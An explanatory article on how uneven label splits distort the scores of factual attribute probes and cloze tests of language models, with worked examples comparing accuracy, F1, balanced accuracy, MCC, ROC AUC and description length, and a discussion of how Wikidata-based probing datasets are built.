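# Label imbalance in factual attribute probes of language models

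## What is a factual attribute probe?

A factual attribute probe is a test of whether a language model holds a certain kind of fact about certain entities, such as which sport an athlete plays, which continent a country belongs to, or whether a person is alive. The tester takes a list of entities, looks up the facts in a database, and checks how often the model gives the same answers. Two kinds of test are common. An activation probe is a small classifier that the tester trains to predict the answer from numbers inside the model. A cloze test is a fill-in-the-blank sentence that the model completes without extra training. Both produce a score that is easy to misread when one answer is much more common than the others.

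### Facts as triples

The correct answers usually come from a knowledge base, a database that stores facts in a uniform format, usually a (subject, relation, object) triple such as (Jimmy Butler, sport, basketball). The subject is the entity, the relation is one of its attributes, and the object is the value of that attribute.

Many of these tests take their triples from Wikidata, a free knowledge base launched in 2012 by the Wikimedia Foundation, which also runs Wikipedia. Volunteers and automated programs edit Wikidata, and by October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. Wikidata calls the three parts of a triple the item, property and value. In the tutorial *Introduction to Wikidata*, for example, the first Star Wars film is an item whose property "director" has the value George Lucas. Lucas is also an item with his own properties, but other values are plain quantities, such as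 the film's duration of 121 minutes.

A property can also have several values at once. Marie Curie was both a physicist and a chemist, so "what is her occupation?" has no single right answer. Researchers often avoid this problem by asking yes-or-no questions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) converted every categorical attribute it studied, including people's occupations, into one-versus-rest tasks, which separate one value from all the others, such as politicians from everyone else. Entities with the answer "yes" are the positive examples, and their share of the dataset is the prevalence of the label.

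### What the model computes when it reads a name

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The model has a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every input token, called the token's activation at that layer.

A layer changes the activations in two steps. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector already there, so the activation at layer 20 is the starting vector for that token plus everything the first 20 layers added.

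A model that reads from left to right computes the activation at each token from only that token and the ones before it. If "Jimmy Butler" is split into two tokens, the activation at "Jimmy" is the same whatever surname follows, and only the one at "Butler" can reflect the full name. Researchers therefore usually read the activation at the last token of the name. If that activation encodes the fact that Butler plays basketball, it may do so in a pattern spread over the whole vector rather than in a single number.

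### The activation probe, step by step

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks to compare ways of reading activations. The basketball example is one of these tasks, and its input is only an athlete's name. "Jimmy Butler" is labeled 1, for basketball, and "Steve Balboni", a baseball player, is labeled 0. The labels come from Stathead, a sports database, but the procedure is the same with labels from Wikidata.

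First the tester runs each name through the model and records the activation at the last token, at some chosen layer. Kantamneni and colleagues found that layer 20 worked best on average for their main model, Gemma-2-9B. The tester then sets some of the examples aside and fits a logistic regression to the rest. This is the formula:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the recorded activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number, the bias. The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total, w·h + b, to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the athlete plays basketball. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a total of 1.5 gives about 0.82. With the usual cut-off, the probe's answer is "basketball" when p is above 0.5.

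The tester fits the probe by choosing w and b so that p is high for the basketball players in the training set and low for everyone else in it. The language model's weights stay fixed. The tester then applies the fitted probe to the examples set aside and counts how many it classifies correctly.

The last step provides most of the evidence. If Butler is in the test set but not in the training set, the probe has never received his label, so a correct answer must come from somewhere else. It may come from the activation, because the language model was trained on basketball reports that mention Butler. It may also come from something cruder, such as a surface cue in the name or the fact that most athletes in the dataset play basketball. An entity-disjoint split, in which no entity appears in both the training set and the test set, rules out only the explanation that the probe memorised that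 person's label.

The choice of negative examples also affects what a probe learns. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with politicians. If the dataset contains only people, labelled as politicians or not, the probe may learn a general signal for political content that would respond equally to the name of a party. If the negatives are random words, the probe may only separate people from everything else. In the basketball task, all the examples are athletes, so a probe cannot solve it by detecting that a name belongs to an athlete.

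The method is older than large language models. Kantamneni and colleagues trace it to computational neuroscience, where researchers used linear decoders to study what biological neural networks represent. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied it to artificial networks and called the classifiers "probes", the name still used today. In image classifiers, they fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer, using the many-class version of the formula above, softmax(Wh + b). They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because they take readings without affecting it. Work on factual attributes had begun a year earlier. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, used logistic regression to predict facts about countries and cities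 from word vectors, which give each name one fixed list of numbers. They took the correct answers from Freebase, a knowledge base that Google later shut down in favour of Wikidata.

### The cloze test, step by step

A cloze test checks the same fact with a fill-in-the-blank sentence. The tester writes a template for the relation, such as "[subject] plays [object]", then fills in the subject and leaves the object blank, as in "Jimmy Butler plays ___". The model assigns a probability to every word that could fill the blank, and the tester checks how highly "basketball" ranks.

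This tradition goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). Its results are out of date as a measure of what models can do, because the largest model it tested, BERT-large, had 340 million parameters. Its definition of knowledge has lasted better: a model knows a fact if it can predict the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact. Petroni and colleagues collected facts from Wikidata and other sources into a benchmark called LAMA and wrote one template by hand for each Wikidata relation. To treat models with different vocabularies alike, they ranked the right answer against a common list of about 21,000 tokens, and they kept only facts whose answer was a single token. If a question had several right answers, they removed the others from the ranking before scoring the one under test. Their main measure, precision at one, gives 1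 when the right answer ranks first and 0 otherwise.

Sample outputs from Petroni and colleagues show how much that rule leaves out. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", BERT-large ranked Rome first and Florence second, though the paper prints the same probability for both. The correct answer is Florence, so the model scored zero. For the profession of Paul Toungui, a politician, its first five suggestions were lawyer, journalist, teacher, doctor and physician, which are all professions but all wrong. Petroni and colleagues observe that BERT-large generally gave answers of the correct type even when they were wrong. A model can evidently learn what sort of word belongs in the blank without learning anything about Toungui, and if most of the people in a test were lawyers, it could earn a good score by always answering "lawyer".

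Researchers still build tests in this form. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which studies how to find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, includes one task on people's countries of citizenship, with 8 sentence templates, and another on their professions, with 24. Each example pairs a sentence with a copy that names someone with a different country or profession. This is useful because a model that gives the same answer for every name will get at most one of the two right.

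### What each test takes for granted

A cloze test assumes that its wording elicits the fact being tested. "Jimmy Butler plays ___" could reasonably continue with "for" or "guard", and a model that ranks those words first may still know which sport he plays. Petroni and colleagues found that some templates worked better than others for the same relation, and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on what the models knew. Poor templates can make a model score below what it knows, but the test also counts lucky guesses as knowledge, so the scores are a lower bound only if such guesses are rare.

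An activation probe doesn't require the model to choose the right word, but it does require the fact to be encoded in a form the probe can read. A linear probe, for example, can find only information that a weighted sum of the activations reveals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, that high accuracy indicates that the information is present in the activations, while low accuracy means either that it is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. Information that a probe can extract is called decodable, whether or not the model uses it.

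A trained probe has its own weights and learns from labelled examples, so its success may partly reflect what it learned from those examples rather than what the network had learned. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a network for recognising handwritten digits before the network had been trained, when its weights were still random. Error on test images fell from 8% for a probe on the input to 2% for probes on these random layers. The network had learned nothing about digits, but its random layers had rearranged the image in a way that made it easier for the probe to learn the digits from the labels.

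The activations of an untrained language model contain no facts about Jimmy Butler, but they differ from one name to the next, so a probe with enough labelled examples can learn which kinds of name tend to go with which label. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing every probe with a control task, in which the labels are random, to see how much the probe can learn on its own.

An untrained prompt does not raise this doubt, because the tester supplies no labels and the answer comes from the model and the wording of the sentence. Even so, the answer may not be knowledge about the individual. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT-large might have picked up associations between subjects and objects from words that often occur together, without "understanding" the sentences that state the facts.

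### Guessing the common answer

In both kinds of test, a simpler strategy is to ignore the entity and always give the most common answer. The class prior is the frequency of each answer before anything is known about the particular person. In a dataset of 100 people, 90 alive and 10 dead, it is 90% alive and 10% dead. Always answering "alive" would be right 90% of the time, and this accuracy is called the majority baseline. A probe with 91% accuracy on the same dataset classifies one more person correctly than the baseline does.

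The formula for the activation probe shows how easily training can arrive at this strategy, which only requires fitting the bias b. If all the weights in w are zero, the activation has no influence and p = σ(b). The value of b that best fits the 100 labels is ln(90/10), or about 2.2, which gives p = 0.9 for everyone. The probe has then learned the class prior, and because 0.9 is above the cut-off, it classifies everyone as alive, including the people who are dead.

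For cloze tests, Petroni and colleagues included a baseline that ranks words by how often they are answers to the relation in the test data, regardless of the subject. They describe it as the upper limit on the performance of a model that always gives the same answers for a relation.

The meaning of a score therefore depends on how far it exceeds such a baseline, and that margin varies widely. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the answer's first token from the activation at the last token of the subject, choosing from the model's entire vocabulary. On facts from T-REx, a collection that aligns Wikidata triples with Wikipedia text, the probes ranked the right token first in 53 to 55% of cases at the best layer, compared with 14 to 18% for the majority baseline. Always giving the same answer cannot explain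 that accuracy. However, they tested only facts for which the right token was already among the model's top three predictions, so the result is weak evidence of how many facts the models hold.

Gupta and colleagues reported much higher scores, but their baseline left much less room for improvement. Their probe reached an average accuracy of 0.90 on yes-or-no attributes of countries it had not seen in training, against 0.86 for the majority baseline. On cities it reached 0.99, against 0.97. The baseline for cities was so high because the dataset turned every administrative district into a separate question, down to individual American counties, and nearly all the answers were "no". Gupta and colleagues called the baseline's predictions "useless", since it always predicted that a city had none of the attributes.

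## How does an uneven split of labels change a probe's score?

Accuracy is an average of two success rates, and the split of labels determines how much each one counts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive examples that a probe labels correctly. The true negative rate (TNR) is the same share for negative examples. A test set of n people with prevalence π contains πn positives and (1 − π)n negatives, so the probe gets TPR·πn + TNR·(1 − π)n answers right. Dividing by n gives:

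accuracy = π·TPR + (1 − π)·TNR

Suppose a probe for politicians has a TPR of 0.60 and a TNR of 0.97, and a tester applies it to 1,000 people, of whom 100 are politicians. The probe correctly labels 60 of the politicians and 873 of the other 900 people, for an accuracy of 0.933. The majority baseline is 0.900. The tester then runs the same probe on 500 politicians and 500 others. It correctly labels 300 of the politicians and 485 of the others, so its accuracy falls to 0.785. The probe and the language model are unchanged, but politicians, on whom the probe does poorly, now make up half of the people tested instead of a tenth.

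For this probe the formula simplifies to 0.97 − 0.37π, so accuracy rises as politicians become rarer. With 10 politicians in 1,000 people, accuracy would be about 0.966, but the majority baseline would be 0.990. When positives are the minority, a probe beats the baseline only if its correct "yes" answers outnumber its false alarms. For this probe, that happens only when politicians make up more than about 4.8% of the people.

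*ChronoLens* (2026), which measures how languages change over time, reports accuracies of 0.95 to 0.97 for probes of speech acts. The most common label made up 0.84 to 0.96 of the test examples, so some of those probes may have done little better than always guessing that label. Accuracy is still the default measure in much of machine learning. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the three, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy.

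The calculation assumes that TPR and TNR stay the same from one sample to the next. This assumption is reasonable if the tester draws both samples from the same pool of politicians and the same pool of other people. It fails if the new negatives are a different kind of people, such as lobbyists instead of athletes. It also fails if the tester refits the probe on the new mix of labels, because the bias b will shift.

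### Precision, recall and F1

Many researchers report F1 when positives are rare. It combines two quantities, which are easiest to define by counting true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Recall is another name for the TPR, and precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct. In the sample with 100 politicians, the probe answers "yes" for 60 politicians and 27 others, so its precision is 60/87, or 0.69, and its F1 is 120/187, or 0.64. In the 500/500 sample, its precision is 300/315, or 0.95, and its F1 is 600/815, or 0.74.

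F1 therefore rises between the same two samples in which accuracy falls, because the F1 formula does not include true negatives. The probe's 97% success rate on non-politicians kept its accuracy high in the first sample, but non-politicians affect F1 only through false positives. These drop from 27 to 15 when the sample contains fewer non-politicians, while true positives rise from 60 to 300.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give an example in which accuracy stays the same when the label split changes. Their classifier has a true positive rate and a true negative rate of 0.6. Its accuracy is 0.6 whether it is tested on 10 positives and 10 negatives or on 5 positives and 15 negatives, but its precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33. They take this as evidence that precision shows a weakness that is not visible in accuracy. That is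 fair, although accuracy stays the same here only because the two rates are equal.

Precision falls sharply when positive examples are very rare. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020), a paper on collecting web text in rare languages, describes a classifier with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.01%. If 10,000 of 100 billion web pages are in the target language, the classifier finds 9,900 of them but also flags about 10 million pages in other languages, so its precision is just under 0.1%.

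Gurnee and colleagues found a similar problem with a language model neuron that identified the titles of research papers with an F1 above 0.95 on their probing dataset. On ordinary text, titles accounted for fewer than half of the neuron's activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the sampled negatives to lower the score.

They also use precision and recall to diagnose what a probe has found. High recall with low precision may mean that the model represents something broader than the label, but precision also depends on class balance. With 10 politicians in 1,000 people, the example probe would have a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.17, and a tester might conclude that it had found a broader concept. On the 500/500 sample, the tester might conclude that the same probe had found a narrower one.

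F1 may also rise only because guessing scores higher. A classifier that answers "yes" for everyone has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). That is 0.18 when 10% of people are politicians and 0.67 when half are. The probe's F1 goes up between the two samples, but its lead over this classifier shrinks from 0.46 to 0.07.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that an uninformed classifier maximises F1 by answering "yes" for everyone. They also show that if a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1, so it is never above 0.5. A tester who tunes the cut-off of a useless probe to maximise F1 will get a probe that labels everyone a politician.

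For this reason, F1 scores for different attributes can't be compared directly. Gurnee and colleagues chose F1 as their main measure because they cared more about the positive class. In their data, half of the examples are positive for each sex and about a sixth for each occupation, so a probe that answered "yes" for everyone would score 0.67 for sex and 0.29 for occupation.

F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive. If the tester makes "not a politician" the positive class, the probe's F1 in the first sample rises from 0.64 to 0.96. For an attribute such as alive or dead, where either answer could be the positive class, an F1 score means little unless the tester states which one was used.

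### Balanced accuracy and Matthews correlation

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, (TPR + TNR)/2. The formula does not include π, so the example probe scores 0.785 in both samples. Balanced accuracy also equals the ordinary accuracy the probe would have on a 50/50 sample. An uninformed classifier that answers "yes" with probability q for every person has a TPR of q and a TNR of 1 − q, so its balanced accuracy is always 0.5.

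Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, compares common measures by their formal properties. Balanced accuracy, which Opitz calls macro recall, does not change with prevalence and has a known score for guessing, while accuracy has neither property.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the probe's answers, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. With TN for true negatives, it is:

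MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), perfect answers score 1 and uninformed guessing scores about 0 at any prevalence. (For a classifier that always gives the same answer, the formula is 0/0, which testers usually count as 0.) The example probe happens to score 0.61 in both samples, but with 10 politicians in 1,000 people it would score 0.31. The scores of real probes are therefore not directly comparable across samples with different prevalence, even though the score for guessing stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues checked their F1 results against MCC and found them largely the same, which is some reassurance that their choice of measure did not drive their conclusions.

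### Scoring the ranking instead of the answers

All of these measures depend on a cut-off, and a probe fitted to few positives may have its cut-off in the wrong place. Suppose it gives every politician a probability of 0.4 and everyone else 0.05. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it labels nobody a politician. On the first sample, its accuracy is 0.900, its balanced accuracy is 0.5 and its F1 is 0, yet its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes for a model's decision about when to intervene in a conversation, warns that accuracy can underestimate what the activations contain in such cases, and uses the area under the ROC curve as its main measure.

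The ROC curve plots the TPR against the false positive rate, 1 − TNR, at every possible cut-off. The example probe gives one point on the curve, with a TPR of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.03. The area under the curve (ROC AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. Scores that carry no information about the label give an area of 0.5.

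Average precision also uses the whole ranking. The tester goes down the list from the highest score, notes the precision each time a politician appears, and averages these values. The result closely approximates the area under the precision-recall curve, and some papers use the two names interchangeably. For uninformed scores, the expected average precision is about π.

Suppose a probe ranks ten people, and the two politicians among them come first and fourth. Of the 16 pairs of a politician and a non-politician, 14 are in the right order, so ROC AUC is 0.875. Precision is 1/1 at the first politician and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 0.75. If the number of non-politicians doubles at every point in the list, the politicians come first and sixth, and 28 of 32 pairs are in the right order. ROC AUC is still 0.875, but average precision drops to 0.67.

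Researchers disagree about whether ROC curves or precision-recall curves are better for uneven labels. Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision-recall curves, because a classifier can have a good-looking ROC curve even when most of its "yes" answers are wrong. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that precision-recall area is superior when positives are rare. They prove that swapping two neighbouring names that are in the wrong order raises ROC AUC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises precision-recall area more near the top. They argue that the choice of measure should depend on which mistakes matter.

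ROC AUC suits most factual probes better than average precision. If the question is whether activations distinguish politicians from other people, a mistake at the bottom of the ranking counts as much as one at the top. Average precision is more suitable if someone plans to use the highest-ranked names, for example to compile a list of politicians.

Average precision is also risky to compare across datasets. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to detect factual errors in a model's reasoning. On biology questions, the probe reached a precision-recall area of 0.43 for Qwen2.5-7B, while a crude baseline based on how low a probability the model assigned to its own text reached 0.52 for Llama3.1-8B. The probe was still the better detector, with a ROC AUC of 0.73 against the baseline's 0.61. The baseline's precision-recall area was probably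 higher because a larger share of Llama's reasoning steps were errors, which raises the score available to any method.

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) divides the area under the precision-recall curve by the prevalence, so that guessing scores about 1 at any prevalence. The maximum score still depends on prevalence, since a perfect probe scores 10 at a prevalence of 10% and only 2 at 50%.

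| Measure | 100 politicians in 1,000 | 500 politicians in 1,000 | Uninformed classifier | Depends on π? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.933 | 0.785 | at most the larger of π and 1 − π | yes |
| Precision | 0.69 | 0.95 | π | yes |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.60 | anything from 0 to 1 | no |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.74 | at most 2π/(1 + π) | yes |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.5 | no |
| Matthews correlation | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 | yes |
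| ROC AUC | needs the full ranking | needs the full ranking | 0.5 | no |
| Average precision | needs the full ranking | needs the full ranking | about π | yes |

### Attributes with many values

When an attribute has more than two values, the tester must also decide whether to average over people or over classes. Suppose the 900 non-politicians are 800 athletes and 100 scientists, and a probe correctly labels 98% of the athletes, 60% of the politicians and 30% of the scientists. Its accuracy averaged over people (the "micro" average) is 0.874, compared with 0.800 for always answering "athlete". Its recall averaged over classes (the "macro" average) is 0.627, compared with 0.333 for the same baseline. The micro average estimates how often the probe is right about a person drawn from this dataset. The macro average is lower because it weights the classes equally, so the probe's 30% on the scientists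 counts as much as its 98% on the athletes.

Macro recall and accuracy can rank different systems first. Opitz re-examined a 2017 competition in which systems classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and the organisers ranked them by macro recall. The two joint winners each scored 68.1%. The fifth-placed system scored 66.9%, but it had the highest accuracy of the top eight, and its recall was much more even across the classes.

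The names of measures can also mislead. If each person has exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy, so it doesn't correct for a dominant class. "Macro F1" can mean either the average of the per-class F1 scores or an F1 computed from precision and recall averaged over the classes. Opitz reports that the two can differ by as much as 0.5.

Both versions of macro F1 depend on the class balance, because they use each class's precision, which changes with the sizes of the other classes. *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) adopts macro F1 for 78 imbalanced tasks on the grounds that it weighs each class equally, but this is true only of the averaging step. Macro recall is the only one of these metrics that treats the classes strictly equally.

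Splitting an attribute into one-versus-rest tasks can create uneven labels even when the attribute's values are equally common. With 50 equally common occupations, only 2% of the labels in each task are positive, so a probe that always predicts "no" is 98% accurate on every task. Averaging accuracy over the tasks still gives 98%.

### Measuring the gain in bits

Another approach is to ask how much uncertainty about the labels a probe removes. Entropy measures the uncertainty that exists before anyone looks at an activation. For a yes-or-no label it is:

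H(π) = −π·log₂ π − (1 − π)·log₂(1 − π)

The entropy of the labels is 1 bit per person at a 50/50 split. At 90/10 it is 0.47 bits, because most answers are easy to guess. Someone who knows only the split would need about 469 bits to record the labels of 1,000 people at 90/10, and 1,000 bits at 50/50.

Knowing the example probe's yes-or-no answers reduces these totals. In the first sample, 60 of the 87 people with a "yes" are politicians, as are 40 of the 913 with a "no". Applying the entropy formula to each group and adding the results gives about 315 bits, a reduction of 154. In the 500/500 sample, the total falls from 1,000 bits to 684, a reduction of 316. The probe removes about a third of the uncertainty in both cases, but the balanced sample started with about twice as much.

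These totals don't account for how hard the probe is to learn. Voita and Titov (2020) account for this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a confident wrong answer takes many more bits than a confident correct one. The sum over all labels is the loss that testers already minimise when they fit a logistic regression, although Flores and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of papers used it to report results.

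Bob does not start with the probe, and Voita and Titov account for this in two ways. The variational code adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The online code avoids sending the weights. Alice first sends a small block of labels, encoded as if every answer were equally likely. She and Bob then train the same probe on that block, Alice uses it to encode the next one, and they repeat this with increasingly large training sets until Bob has all the labels. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well uses more bits on the early blocks, so the total measures how easily the label can be learned as well as how accurately it can be predicted.

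One test probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech and for a control task with random tags. At the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). Description length, measured with a variational code, gave the more sensible result, since it was shorter for the real tags (163,000 bits) than for the random ones (267,000 bits). Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

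Uneven labels can inflate a probe's compression ratio. Voita and Titov report compression relative to a uniform code, which treats every answer as equally likely. On the sample with 100 politicians, the uniform code uses 1,000 bits and the class prior alone uses 469, so a ratio of 2.1 is possible without any activations. Subtracting the probe's description length from 469 bits measures what the probe adds to the class prior. If the result is negative, learning the probe took more bits than it saved.

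*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the total amount by which the activations can reduce uncertainty about the label, and recommends the best-performing probe even if it is complex. That is sensible for testing whether the activations contain the information at all. Description length better shows whether a probe can learn the information from a limited number of examples, which is usually all that is available for a rare label.

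### Few minority examples, wide intervals

A different measure cannot make up for having too few positive examples. In the first sample, the TPR of 0.60 is estimated from only 100 politicians, and its 95% Wilson confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.69. The TNR is estimated from 900 people, so its interval is narrower, at 0.96 to 0.98. If the sample had contained 10 politicians and the probe had found 6 of them, the interval for the TPR would be 0.31 to 0.83, which is too wide to tell whether the probe finds most politicians.

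Balanced accuracy inherits this uncertainty, because it gives the less certain rate half of the weight. Its standard error is:

½·√(TPR(1 − TPR)/n₊ + TNR(1 − TNR)/n₋)

With n₊ = 100 politicians (positives) and n₋ = 900 others (negatives), the 95% margin of error on the probe's score is about ±0.05. Nearly 99% of the variance comes from the politicians, so adding a million non-politicians would barely change the margin. With 500 of each, the same total, the margin is about ±0.02.

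Accuracy has a narrower interval, 0.92 to 0.95 in the first sample, but its lead over the baseline is what matters, and that lead is small. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) illustrates this with a 253-item test from Japanese investor relations, where the majority baseline is 0.549. A model with an accuracy of 0.56 has an interval of 0.498 to 0.620, so the test cannot show that the model is better than always predicting the majority label.

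Comparing the two methods person by person gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their scores, because only the people on whom they disagree affect it. The politician probe disagrees with "no for everyone" on 87 people, and is right on 60 of them and wrong on 27. Its lead is therefore 33 people in 1,000, with a 95% margin of about 18. The lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about three.

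## How are attribute datasets drawn from Wikidata, and does their label balance matter?

Researchers who build a probing dataset from a knowledge base decide which people to include and how many to take from each class, so a split such as 100 politicians and 900 other people is usually a choice. These decisions set the baseline that a probe has to beat. Gurnee and colleagues used Wikidata to build five datasets about people, covering sex, living status, occupation, athletes' sports and political party. Kantamneni and colleagues later reused four of them, so how they were built affects more than one set of results.

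### From a Wikidata entry to a labelled passage

Gurnee and colleagues started from a full download of Wikidata. For each attribute, they made a table of the names and values of every person who had a value for it. Many names belong to more than one person. In those cases, they kept the entry with the most Wikidata properties, as a rough guide to which person a text is likely to refer to.

This rule will produce some wrong labels. A basketball player and a computer scientist are both named Michael Jordan, so a passage about the computer scientist could enter the dataset with the label "athlete". People with several occupations cause a similar problem. Arnold Schwarzenegger has been an actor and a politician, and if a tester labels him only "actor", he becomes a negative example in the politician task.

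They then searched for the names in the test portion of The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text from many sources. The language models they studied, the Pythia family, were trained on the same collection. They discarded any name that appeared only once and turned each remaining match into a passage of up to 128 tokens ending with the name, with padding at the start if the document had too little text before it. Passages in the sex dataset contain about 115 tokens of real text on average, so the model has usually processed a paragraph before it reaches the name. In the basketball task, the input is the name alone.

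They then limited each name to three passages per dataset, so a dataset of 6,000 passages must contain at least 2,000 different names. Without this limit, a few famous people could supply a large share of the examples, and a neuron that responded to one president might look like a neuron for politicians.

Finally, they probed only the activations at the surname tokens. First names are a strong clue to a person's sex, and probing only the surname weakens that clue, although attention can still carry information from the first name to the surname.

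Gurnee and colleagues report scores on a held-out test set, but their account of how they built the Wikidata datasets does not mention keeping all passages about the same person in the same split. Most people in the data probably have two or three passages. If a random split puts 80% of the passages in the training set, a test passage about someone with three passages has a 96% chance of sharing its name with at least one training passage. This overlap is a small concern for probes that use a single neuron, because they have too few parameters to memorise thousands of names, but a larger one for probes that use a whole activation. Anyone who trains whole-activation probes on these passages should split them by name first.

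### Equal classes, uneven questions

The five datasets differ in how many values they cover:

| Attribute | Values | Passages | Average share of positives | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | female, male | 6,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Living status | alive, dead | 6,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Political party | Democratic, Republican | 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sport | American football, association football, baseball, basketball, ice hockey | 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
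| Occupation | actor, athlete, journalist, politician, researcher, singer | 6,000 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The shares of positives fit a design in which every value is equally common, but they don't prove it. If each passage has exactly one of K values, the average share of positives over the K one-versus-rest tasks is always 1/K. A sex dataset that was 80% male would have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, which still average 0.50. The totals are better evidence, since 6,000 passages for six occupations and 5,000 for five sports suggest 1,000 passages for each value.

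If a dataset has six occupations with 1,000 passages each, the politician task has 1,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, and a probe that always predicts "no" is right 83% of the time. Adding a seventh occupation with 1,000 passages would raise that baseline to 86% without changing the politician passages. A tester could get an even split by keeping all 1,000 politician passages and taking 200 from each of the other occupations, but this would discard 4,000 passages.

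Attributes with two values don't have this problem, but each counts as two tasks in the list of features. "Is female" and "is male" use the same passages with the labels swapped, so a logistic regression for one is the same as for the other with the signs reversed, and good scores on both are a single piece of evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues kept only one task for each of these attributes.

### Who counts as "not a politician"?

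The choice of negatives determines what a probe has to tell apart. In the occupation dataset, the negatives for politicians are actors, athletes, journalists, researchers and singers. A high score therefore shows that the activations separate politicians from these five groups. It is weaker evidence that they separate politicians from judges, diplomats or lobbyists, because the dataset has no classes for them.

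Journalists are probably the hardest of the five groups, since text about them often concerns politics. Suppose a probe responds to political content in general, and wrongly labels 30% of journalists as politicians but only 2% of the other negatives. If the five groups are equally common, its false positive rate is 7.6%. The rate would be 2.6% if journalists made up 2% of the negatives, and 30% if all the negatives were journalists. With a true positive rate of 0.90, balanced accuracy would be 0.91, 0.94 and 0.80 respectively. The share of politicians can be the same in all three cases, so a measure that corrects for prevalence can still be inflated by easy negatives.

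For features of text, Gurnee and colleagues deliberately mixed different kinds of negatives. Their dataset for the phrase "social security" had 2,000 passages that ended with the phrase, 4,000 that ended with "social" and a different second word, and 4,000 that ended with "security" after a different first word, so detecting either word alone was not enough. For a feature that marks the numerators of fractions, they drew half of the negatives from denominators and half from random tokens. A comparable design for politicians would use two kinds of negatives: people in other occupations, and political text that names no politician, such as mentions of parties. A probe that detected only political content would then fail on the second group.

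Scores for the same label can vary widely between datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the activations of Gemma-2-9B for two tasks about politicians. The ROC AUC was 0.98 on the occupation dataset and 0.75 on a dataset of historical figures. The tasks differ in their negatives and also in their inputs, since the second uses names without a passage of text. Still, a reader who saw only the first result would be much more confident that the model represents who is a politician than one who saw only the second.

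### Proportions in Wikidata and in text

Wikidata is much less balanced than these datasets. It has more entries for men than for women, and a few occupations account for a large share of the people in it. This is partly because volunteers write about people who interest them, and automated programs import whole databases, which can add many athletes or researchers at once.

Living status is also hard to label because Wikidata records when people died rather than whether they are alive. If an entry has no date of death, the person may be living, or nobody may have entered the date. Labeling all such people "alive" makes that class larger and less accurate.

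Wikidata's label proportions are not necessarily more natural than an even split, because the proportions change when a tester looks for people in text. Suppose a knowledge base contains two politicians, each mentioned 50 times in a collection of text, and eight athletes, each mentioned five times. Politicians make up 20% of the people but 71% of the mentions. If the tester keeps at most three passages per name, politicians make up 20% of the passages.

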